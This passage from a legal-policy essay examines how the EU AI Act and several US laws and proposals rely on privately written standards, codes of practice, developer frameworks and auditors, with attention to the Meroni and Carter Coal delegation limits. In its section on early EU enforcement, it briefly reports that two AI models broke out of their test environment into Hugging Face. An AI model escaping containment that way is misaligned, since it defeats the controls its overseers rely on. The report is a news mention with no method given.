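4. The Commission does not review the organisations' choices closely enough to make them its own.
5. Therefore some harmonised standards breach the *Meroni* limit.

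The Court of Justice has neither accepted nor squarely rejected this conclusion, although it had good opportunities to raise the problem in 2016 and 2024.

Since *James Elliott*, it has been harder to defend the system by saying that standards have no public force because companies may ignore them. A text that is part of EU law and changes what an authority must presume can hardly lack all public force. *Fra.bo* also suggests that courts should look at what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Still, standards are easier to defend than the scrap levy because companies have no duty to follow them, whereas Meroni could not escape the levy by making its steel differently.

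The *Meroni* argument is much more convincing against some harmonised standards than others, because how much discretion the organisations have depends on the standard. If a law requires that a plug not give people electric shocks, the engineers who decide how thick its insulation should be make fairly few policy choices. But if a law requires only that an AI model not create an "unacceptable" risk of biological misuse, whoever sets the threshold, rather than the legislature, decides how much risk the public should bear.

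Most of the disagreement is about the Commission's review. Defenders of the review say the Commission controls each stage by writing the request, assessing the draft and deciding whether to cite it. National officials can block the request, and any government can object to the resulting standard. Since late 2018 the Commission has also cited standards through formal decisions. On this view, the private body only proposes a text and the Commission gives it legal effect, much as it did with the Single Resolution Board's plan for Banco Popular.

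This reply is strong in theory, but the Regulation leaves two gaps in it. First, the organisations help assess their own work, because the Commission makes the assessment "together with" them. Second, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, cite only part of it or ask for a revision, but it cannot edit the text, and the organisations decide what any revision says. In 1958 the Court thought that a power to refuse approval was not enough.

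The comparison with the scrap scheme is inexact because companies had to pay the levy unless the High Authority stepped in, whereas a harmonised standard gives nobody any protection until the Commission acts. Requiring approval first is a stronger check than a veto that an official may forget to use, but it works only if somebody reads the text with enough knowledge to question it. The Commission relies on outside consultants to assess drafts, and CEN-CENELEC reports that ANEC wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace them. That reform would do more to answer the *Meroni* argument than another consumer seat on a technical committee.

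Judicial review somewhat strengthens the defenders' case, because the Court can now interpret a harmonised standard and annul the decision to cite it, whereas the Brussels scrap bodies were beyond its reach. However, the Court cannot make CEN or CENELEC explain their choices, and a standard normally comes without reasons that a judge could test. A committee might, for example, have set the pass mark at 95% because most of its members could accept that figure.

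So the argument probably fails against harmonised standards in general, but it could succeed against a standard that settled a major policy question after a cursory review. The Court would then probably annul the citation, and the standard would lose its presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC could still publish it, and developers could still choose to follow it.

The Commission can reduce this risk when it writes the request. For the pathogen rule, it could specify which kinds of biological help a model must refuse, set the pass mark at 95% and explain that choice. CEN and CENELEC would then work out how to run the test, which is closer to the executive work that *Meroni* allows. The Commission would have to issue a new decision whenever it wanted a higher mark, and the organisations could still refuse to write the standard. If EU law let the Commission adopt a common specification when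 they refused, it would no longer need their consent, but it would need staff who knew enough about biology and AI to write the specification.

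## Standards and codes of practice under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It states many of its safety duties in broad terms and relies on other texts for the detail. These can be harmonised standards, common specifications that the Commission adopts, or codes of practice that outside experts draft with the Commission's help.

The Act treats high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. High-risk systems include tools for sensitive decisions, such as choosing job applicants, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, their developers must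 test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A rule on help with biological weapons would therefore fill in the details of Article 55, not of the duties for high-risk systems.

### What a company gains from each text

Article 40, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, extends the presumption of conformity to high-risk systems and general-purpose models that meet a cited harmonised standard. For certain biometric systems, providers may also use the cheaper procedure of assessing their own systems, but only if they have fully applied the standards or common specifications. Otherwise, an independent body must carry out the assessment.

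Common specifications under Article 41 are a fallback. The Commission may adopt one only after it has asked the standards organisations for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that does not fit the request or does not do enough to address fundamental rights. A common specification creates the same presumption as a harmonised standard, and a company that departs from it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission would have to ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard before it could turn the pathogen rule into a common specification.

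A code of practice has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. Under Articles 53 and 55, the developer of a general-purpose model may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. But codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. When a developer relies on a code, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, therefore does not have to start by presuming that the developer's safeguards work.

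A developer may lawfully follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard, but it must then show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it expected such developers to compare their measures with the code's, and warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For developers that signed the code, it would mainly check whether they were keeping their commitments. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

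| Text | Who writes it | Who gives it legal effect | Company that follows it | Company that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | The Commission, by citing it | Authorities presume compliance | Must prove compliance another way |
| Common specification | The Commission | The Commission, unless national officials block it | Authorities presume compliance | Must justify an equivalent solution |
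| Code of practice | Independent experts, with developers and others commenting | The Commission and national representatives, by finding it adequate | May use it as evidence, without a presumption | Must show alternative adequate means |

### The late standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has done the drafting. The standards were originally due in April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that a new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Meeting that deadline would still have left companies no time to apply the standards.

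Disagreement caused much of the delay. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported in 2024 that the committee had struggled to agree on what new standards should cover. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with structure, scope and level of detail. The Commission had considered whether an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, could support the Act's duty to run a quality management system. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it decided against this because the standard and the Act understood "risk" in fundamentally different ways.

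In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target. A small group can settle wording faster, but consumer and civil rights organisations that had not yet found the money or staff to take part had little chance of joining.

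The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for a provider's quality management system. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers how a company organises its compliance work and does not specify what an AI system may do.

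None of this work would give a developer a presumption of conformity for its biological safeguards. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes the 2025 request as covering the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission would have to make a new request for a standard on the pathogen rule.

### How the delay changed the law

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. Those for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment were the first due, in August 2026, and were postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the reasons were the late standards, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

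A private committee's slow progress therefore helped to persuade Parliament and the Council to postpone public duties by a year or more, although CEN and CENELEC had no legal power to postpone them. Companies that expected the duties to be expensive could benefit from delay as well as from lenient standards, and some of those companies sent experts to the committee. This was a bad incentive, whether or not anyone deliberately obstructed the work.

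The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, would have made the incentive worse by letting the committee's pace directly influence the start date. The duties would have begun a fixed time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so a further delay in JTC 21 will not postpone the duties unless the legislature votes again.

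The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers of these models have no harmonised standard to follow and depend on a code of practice.

### Who wrote the General-Purpose AI Code

The AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from autumn 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, and about a thousand participants could comment, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs responsible for the part on safety. Participants had until 30 March 2025 to send written feedback on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025.

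Developers influenced the code but did not write it. Besides commenting like everyone else, they attended separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them a real advantage over campaign groups that could only send in comments. They still had less control than the coal producers or the poultry associations had over the American codes of the 1930s, because the chairs could reject developers' proposals.

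The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter is only for the few that make models with systemic risk, as the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate. At the time, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act that gave it "general validity" across the Union. The Act did not explain what general validity would mean for a developer that had not signed. The Omnibus has since removed this power, on the ground that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval. A developer may rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board have found adequate.

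The Commission's first list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. Meta and the Chinese developers still had to obey Article 55 if they offered models with systemic risk in the EU.

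### Risk tiers that each developer sets

A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risk, give it to the AI Office, and follow it. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But it does not set the level at which any of these risks becomes too great.

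Each developer uses "systemic risk tiers" to judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to make that judgment and why the method is good enough. It must allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it may not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

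Suppose two developers test how much their models help beginners plan laboratory work with a dangerous virus. The first sets its critical tier at a 20% improvement over beginners who use only the internet, and the second sets its tier at 50%. If a model gave a 30% improvement, the first developer would have to add safeguards or hold it back, while the second might release it without them. Both could be following the Code if each had a good justification for its tier.

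The chapter treats safeguards similarly. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. A signatory could adopt the pathogen rule as one of its safeguards, but the Code would not require other signatories to do the same.

There are decent reasons for this flexibility. The science of measuring dangerous capabilities is young, and a single number fixed in 2025 might have been obsolete within months. Developers also know their own models best. The main objection to the coal code was that it let companies impose rules on their rivals, and a developer that sets its own tier does not do that.

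The weakness is that the developer decides how much danger other people should accept. It earns money from releasing the model, while the public bears most of the harm if the tier is too high. Competition can also push tiers upwards, because a developer with a strict tier may lose customers to a laxer competitor. Signatories must generally bring in independent outside evaluators, but if an evaluator finds that a model gives a 30% improvement, the developer's tier still determines whether that is acceptable.

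The AI Office is the main check on this. It can tell a developer that its tier is poorly justified, and if the developer doesn't change the tier, the Office can argue that the developer has breached Article 55 itself. The Code therefore depends on the Office being willing and able to challenge developers' judgments about biology.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to take corrective measures, and restrict access to a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

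The AI Office's first formal step was to send developers "simple" requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than the name suggests. Such requests let the Office compare what a company promised with what it did.

In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It separates four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It also includes a detailed checklist for companies. The analysis interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, using the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding law and its purpose.

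That treatment matters more than the checklist itself, because a voluntary text written by independent experts is acquiring an official interpretation, and a company that ignores it would be taking a risk. Still, the interpretation comes from a public body, which makes it less troubling than if the code gained force through a private body's revision.

The Office may not have the staff to check the harder parts of the Code. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They must cover several large developers and four named risks, including biological weapons. In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council called on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts.

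Events in July had already shown how much the Office depends on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on the models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

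### Who decides what counts as fair

The most persistent criticism of the Act's standards is about fundamental rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making by making the draft Act's vague requirements precise. They wrote that these bodies had little experience of fundamental rights and were open to industry influence.

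A hiring tool shows why this worries lawyers. The Act requires providers of such tools to look for bias in their data and take steps against it. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would select 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. To select 50 from each, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first group and accept ten unqualified people from the second. If the measure of qualification reflects past discrimination, selecting equal numbers might be fairer. An engineer can calculate both results, but choosing between them is a question of equality law and politics.

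In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It relied partly on a legal paper it had commissioned that year, which argued that standard-setting must respect the EU's principles of transparency and participation. The group reasoned that, because the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, the Commission should apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including declarations of interest.

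The Commission replied in February 2026 that a survey within JTC 21 had found that more than half of the experts came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent. An association of small firms leads the working group on risk and quality management, and Europe's trade union confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that drafting needs technical knowledge, that companies are the main users of standards, and that conflict-of-interest rules would shut out experts from AI providers altogether.

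The survey is largely inconclusive. The Commission holds no official figures on who the experts represent, and the list of members does not show their employers. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. A consultant could count as independent while advising an AI company. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The Commission helps fund consumer, environmental and labour groups, but the grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer association ANEC, cover their work on all standards, from toys to AI.

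In an annex to the Commission's reply, the standards bodies pointed to their public newsletters and to the public enquiry on each finished draft. Their rules keep working documents confidential. The Commission added that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the final version, and that the ruling that gave the public access to harmonised standards therefore does not cover drafts. This is a fair reading of the ruling, but it means people can read a proposed standard only after the committee has largely settled the arguments behind it.

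The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepts that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

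The Commission's review of standards is the best answer to the critics. For the AI Act, the Commission has decided to use its own experts instead of outside consultants. They apply the checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed on for the consultants. Under that checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, use reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law.

For questions of rights, though, it may be hard to write a standard that meets all these criteria. If standard-setters require every provider of hiring tools to equalise selection rates, they are interpreting equality law. They could instead require providers to choose a suitable measure of fairness and record their reasons, which would leave providers plenty of room for choice. The second approach is probably better, because a regulator or court can still reject a provider's choice. But it gives providers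 much less certainty, which was the main reason for having a standard.

### Which text is most exposed under *Meroni*

Common specifications raise the fewest problems under the *Meroni* limit on giving outside bodies discretion over policy, because the Commission adopts them itself under a power the legislature gave it. The Commission must still stay within the Act. The treaties allow it to implement a law but reserve the law's essential elements for the legislature, so an opponent might object if a common specification decided how much risk of a biological attack Europeans must accept.

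The Code leaves far more to private choice, but it is less vulnerable than this suggests. A developer's tier binds only that developer, whereas Meroni objected to paying a levy that others had calculated. Public authorities also assessed the text of the Code, much as they assessed the plan for Banco Popular, and the Code creates no presumption. The Omnibus further reduced the Code's vulnerability by removing the Commission's power to give it general validity.

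This could change if the AI Office started to treat the leading signatories' tiers as the measure of what Article 55 requires, and rejected a smaller developer's tier simply because it differed from theirs. Private choices would then govern companies that had never accepted them, and *Fra.bo*, the case about copper fittings, suggests that the Court would look at the practical effect. The smaller developer might find it hard to challenge the assessment that the Code is adequate, since the assessment does not order anyone to do anything. The developer would probably have to wait for a decision against it and contest the Code's role when challenging that decision.

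Harmonised standards are the most exposed to legal challenge, because they have a strong legal effect and, where the law is vague, a private committee chooses their substance. A challenger could quote the Commission's letter to the Ombudsman, in which it wrote that it was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance", provided that they satisfy the law and procedure.

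The Commission's decision to use its own reviewers weakens that argument, as does the Ombudsman's finding, to a lesser degree. But an ombudsman looks for bad administration, while a court applying *Meroni* would ask who made the policy choice. The court would probably uphold EN 18286, since it mostly concerns how a company organises its work. It would be more likely to strike down a standard that fixed one measure of fairness for every hiring tool.

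A future standard on biological misuse could be even more open to challenge, and the Act gives developers reasons to want one. They may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is available, and following a standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. If the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standard without specifying an acceptable level of risk, they would make the choice that the Code now leaves to each developer. Every company that followed the standard would then benefit from the presumption, including companies whose own risk tiers had been stricter.

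Parliament and the Council avoided this problem for another kind of misuse when they passed the Omnibus. They banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it designed its system to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals mention refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards but require neither. The elected bodies decided what AI must not produce, and engineers can work out how to prevent it. A ban on releasing models that foreseeably give serious help with biological weapons could take the same form, but the legislature would have to define "serious help" precisely enough to keep the standards committee from defining it instead.

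## American laws and proposals that lean on private AI safety rules

Congress has not passed a general statute on catastrophic risks from AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. State legislators, members of Congress and the White House have all left much of the content of their laws and proposals to private parties. Developers write many of the safeguards themselves, and outside auditors increasingly assess those safeguards. No court has decided whether any of these arrangements gives private parties too much power, so any assessment has to rely on cases from other industries, such as coal, telephone service and horse racing.

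### Holding a developer to its own rule

California enacted SB 53, the country's first law on frontier AI safety, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. *SB 53* requires each developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, implement and publish a frontier safety framework for its most capable models. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

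Suppose one developer puts the pathogen rule in its framework and promises to check the identity of every researcher who asks for an exception. If it quietly drops the checks, the Attorney General can sue. A rival whose framework never mentioned identity checks has no duty to perform them.

The objection in *Carter Coal* was that smaller coal producers would have to follow working hours set by their competitors. That objection is very weak against SB 53, because the state requires every large developer to have a framework and each developer decides most of what its own framework contains.

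A critic could still argue that the state has let a company define an offence, because the Attorney General enforces whatever the company wrote. SB 53 also compels a developer to make these promises, whereas parties to an ordinary contract choose to make theirs. But it avoids the problem from 1936, because it does not compel anyone to follow another company's promises. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

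A more serious practical weakness of SB 53 is that a developer may rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a developer's framework requires its models to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and its new model refuses only 85%. The developer can lower the requirement to 80% on 1 March, release the model the same day, and explain the change at the end of the month. The Attorney General could penalize the developer for giving no explanation or a false one, but not for giving an unconvincing one.

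The law avoids conflict with *Carter Coal* because each developer is free to choose its own rule, but that freedom also limits what the law can achieve. California could reduce this problem without giving any company power over its rivals. The legislature could require a developer to wait sixty days after publishing a weaker framework before it takes effect, and let a public office reject it in that time. It could also require developers to keep their old safeguards on models they have already released.

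SB 53 might eventually give private standards more force, because it requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If the Attorney General argued that a framework was unlawful because it ignored the Frontier Model Forum's list of safeguards, the Forum's members would in effect have made a rule for developers outside it. That argument would probably fail, because the statute requires developers to describe their approach, not to adopt any standard. Adding a sentence to the statute that lets developers depart from industry practice if they give reasons would remove the doubt.

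New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

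Unlike California, New York gave a regulator broad power to make rules. That regulator is the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Department might be able to stop developers from weakening their frameworks without notice, depending on how courts read its authority. If it required every framework to include the industry body's pathogen rule, it would incorporate a private text by reference. The Department would then do best to adopt a fixed edition of the rule after public comment, because the companies that wrote the rule would compete with some of the firms bound by it.

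The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the Department may also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents. This raises much less concern because a public body wrote the text and a public office chooses it, so no developer gains influence over its rivals.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Some states reward companies for following an outside standard instead of punishing them for breaking a promise. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging people to harm others or commit crimes, among other things. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a framework for managing AI risk. The Act names one, the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards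 and Technology (NIST), and accepts others that are nationally or internationally recognised.

NIST is a federal agency, so relying on its profile does not delegate anything to a private body. But the Act refers to the profile's "most recent version", so NIST can change the terms of a Texas defence by revising the profile. An opponent might object that Texas has let the federal government write part of its law, but could not call NIST a self-interested competitor.

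The reference to other recognised frameworks does allow the use of private texts. The most likely candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. Texas applies a demanding test to private delegation, and its courts treat the power to decide when an existing law applies as legislative. An opponent could argue that ISO now has some of that power, because meeting its standard can defeat the state's case.

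The state would have fairly good replies. A company can win without the ISO standard, and a judge still decides whether a framework counts as recognised and whether the company complied with it. In the poultry case, Chief Justice Hughes also distinguished binding codes from laws that merely give private groups privileges or immunities. It is also unclear who would bring the challenge. Developers benefit from the defence, and only the Texas Attorney General can enforce the Act, so the Attorney General has the most reason to object but is also responsible for defending state law.

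The Texas legislature could remove most of the remaining doubt by naming an edition of each private standard, or by letting the Attorney General decide which frameworks qualify. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, partly took the second approach. As first passed, it gave a defence to a company that found and cured a violation and followed the latest versions of NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The company could instead follow an equivalent framework or one the Attorney General had designated. Colorado postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect, so the 2024 text is mainly useful as an example of drafting. Its designation clause is better than the Texas wording, but its automatic reference to ISO's latest version is worse.

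These defences would do little for biosecurity. NIST's profile includes assistance with biological and chemical weapons among the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to manage them, but it sets no threshold that a model must meet. A company could follow it carefully and still release a model that answers many dangerous requests. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation because it concerns how a company organises its work. A safe harbour that protected the public would have to require a measurable result, and the state would have to approve how that result is measured.

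### Private regulators with a government licence

Under a more ambitious approach, private bodies would do most of the regulating and the government would regulate those bodies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose the outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to achieve the outcome.

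Suppose a government decides that a model may give useful help with no more than one in a thousand dangerous requests on a secret test. One private regulator might require its clients to apply the pathogen rule, and another might require them to remove dangerous material from the training data. A developer of open-weight models would choose the second, because it cannot control refusals once people have downloaded a model. Having a choice of regulators answers the complaint, almost unavoidable with a single industry rule, that some companies must use a method that suits only their rivals.

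The legal difficulty is that a private regulator's clients must obey rules that no official has approved. Each company must choose a regulator, much as racehorse trainers had to accept the horseracing Authority's rules in order to work, although defenders can say that the government sets the goal and that companies may change regulators. The arrangement would be much easier to defend under the federal subordination test if the government approved each regulator's rulebook when licensing it and also approved later changes. But it would then lose some of the speed that makes private regulation attractive.

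This approach is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk. A government can compare factory inspectors by counting accidents each year. But if nobody has yet used AI to make a biological weapon, strict and lenient regulators will have the same record, and companies will have good reason to prefer the lenient ones. The government would have to judge regulators by tests instead, so it would need much of the expertise it had hoped private regulators would supply.

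In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Developers would have little basis for a *Carter Coal* objection, because they could choose not to take part. Victims of such misuse would have more reason to object, because they could lose a claim due to a certificate from a body they never chose. This objection probably wouldn't defeat the scheme, since legislatures may generally change the rules on negligence. It would be easier to answer if a public official had to confirm each certificate before it could block a victim's claim.

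California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, tried to combine these ideas. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" based on their plans for reducing risk. Developers certified by these organizations would have had protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The Attorney General could have withdrawn a designation if, for instance, an organization lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The bill stalled in committee that year.

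In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a simpler measure, SB 315, which resembles the laws of California and New York but adds independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework is applying a text the developer chose, and so has much less influence over what the developer must do than an auditor who decides whether the framework is good enough. The main federal bill gives these two jobs to different bodies.

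### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred agreements to legislation. At the launch of the White House accord on 29 September 2026, the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord.

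Trump's AI task force announced its first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

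The accord delegates no governmental power because it carries no penalty or other legal effect. The six companies could write the January standards alone, without a public official's approval. The auditors' powers would come from their contracts, so Judge Duncan's objections to private searches would not apply. A developer that had not joined the accord could ignore it.

The accord could still acquire legal force in several ways. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. If a signatory advertised that an outside auditor monitored its models but had never hired one, the Commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive. That would only hold the company to what it had said, much as SB 53 does.

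The government could also buy AI services only from companies that meet the January standards. A buyer may normally choose its suppliers, and a contract condition on the services it buys would probably be lawful. Requiring suppliers to apply the standards to all their business would be harder to defend, especially if the government also penalised developers that refused. The 1935 coal statute combined a punitive tax with a refusal to buy from producers outside the code.

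The risk would be greatest if Congress simply made the January standards binding on the whole industry. Six companies would then have written rules for their competitors, as the poultry associations did. To avoid this, Congress could treat the standards as a proposal that an agency could adopt or change after hearing from developers that had not signed.

The companies remain subject to antitrust law even if their accord is voluntary. An agreement to hire auditors is unlikely to cause trouble, but an agreement to refuse certain customers or delay certain models might, because it limits competition. Encouragement from the White House does not make such an agreement lawful. Congress could give safety agreements a narrow exemption and require an agency to approve each one, as the 1937 coal statute did for prices.

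### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main AI safety bill before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and for new language on containing AI models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

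The bill assigns most duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under this definition, help with biological weapons counts if the information is not already public.

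A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, must publish a framework and follow it. The developer identifies its own risk thresholds, as under SB 53. But the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks after public notice and comment, and review them every year. An outside auditor checks each year whether the developer has followed its framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

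A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, must also hire an independent verification organisation. This private body judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get the licence it needs from the Under Secretary, the organisation must submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

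The pathogen rule could enter this system in three ways. A developer could put it in its own framework, which would bind only that developer. The Under Secretary could make one edition of it a minimum requirement, which would be ordinary incorporation by reference. Or a verification organisation could use it as a benchmark when judging its clients.

Suppose a very large developer's model refuses 90% of the requests on the pathogen test, and the verification organisation thinks 95% is necessary. The organisation reports the deficiency to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time and recommends a better filter. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the organisation has another week to judge whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond but does not directly order it to install the filter.

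If the organisation decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model, so on the scale of auditor powers, the private organisation does little more than report. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, while a final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding.

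#### The argument over verification

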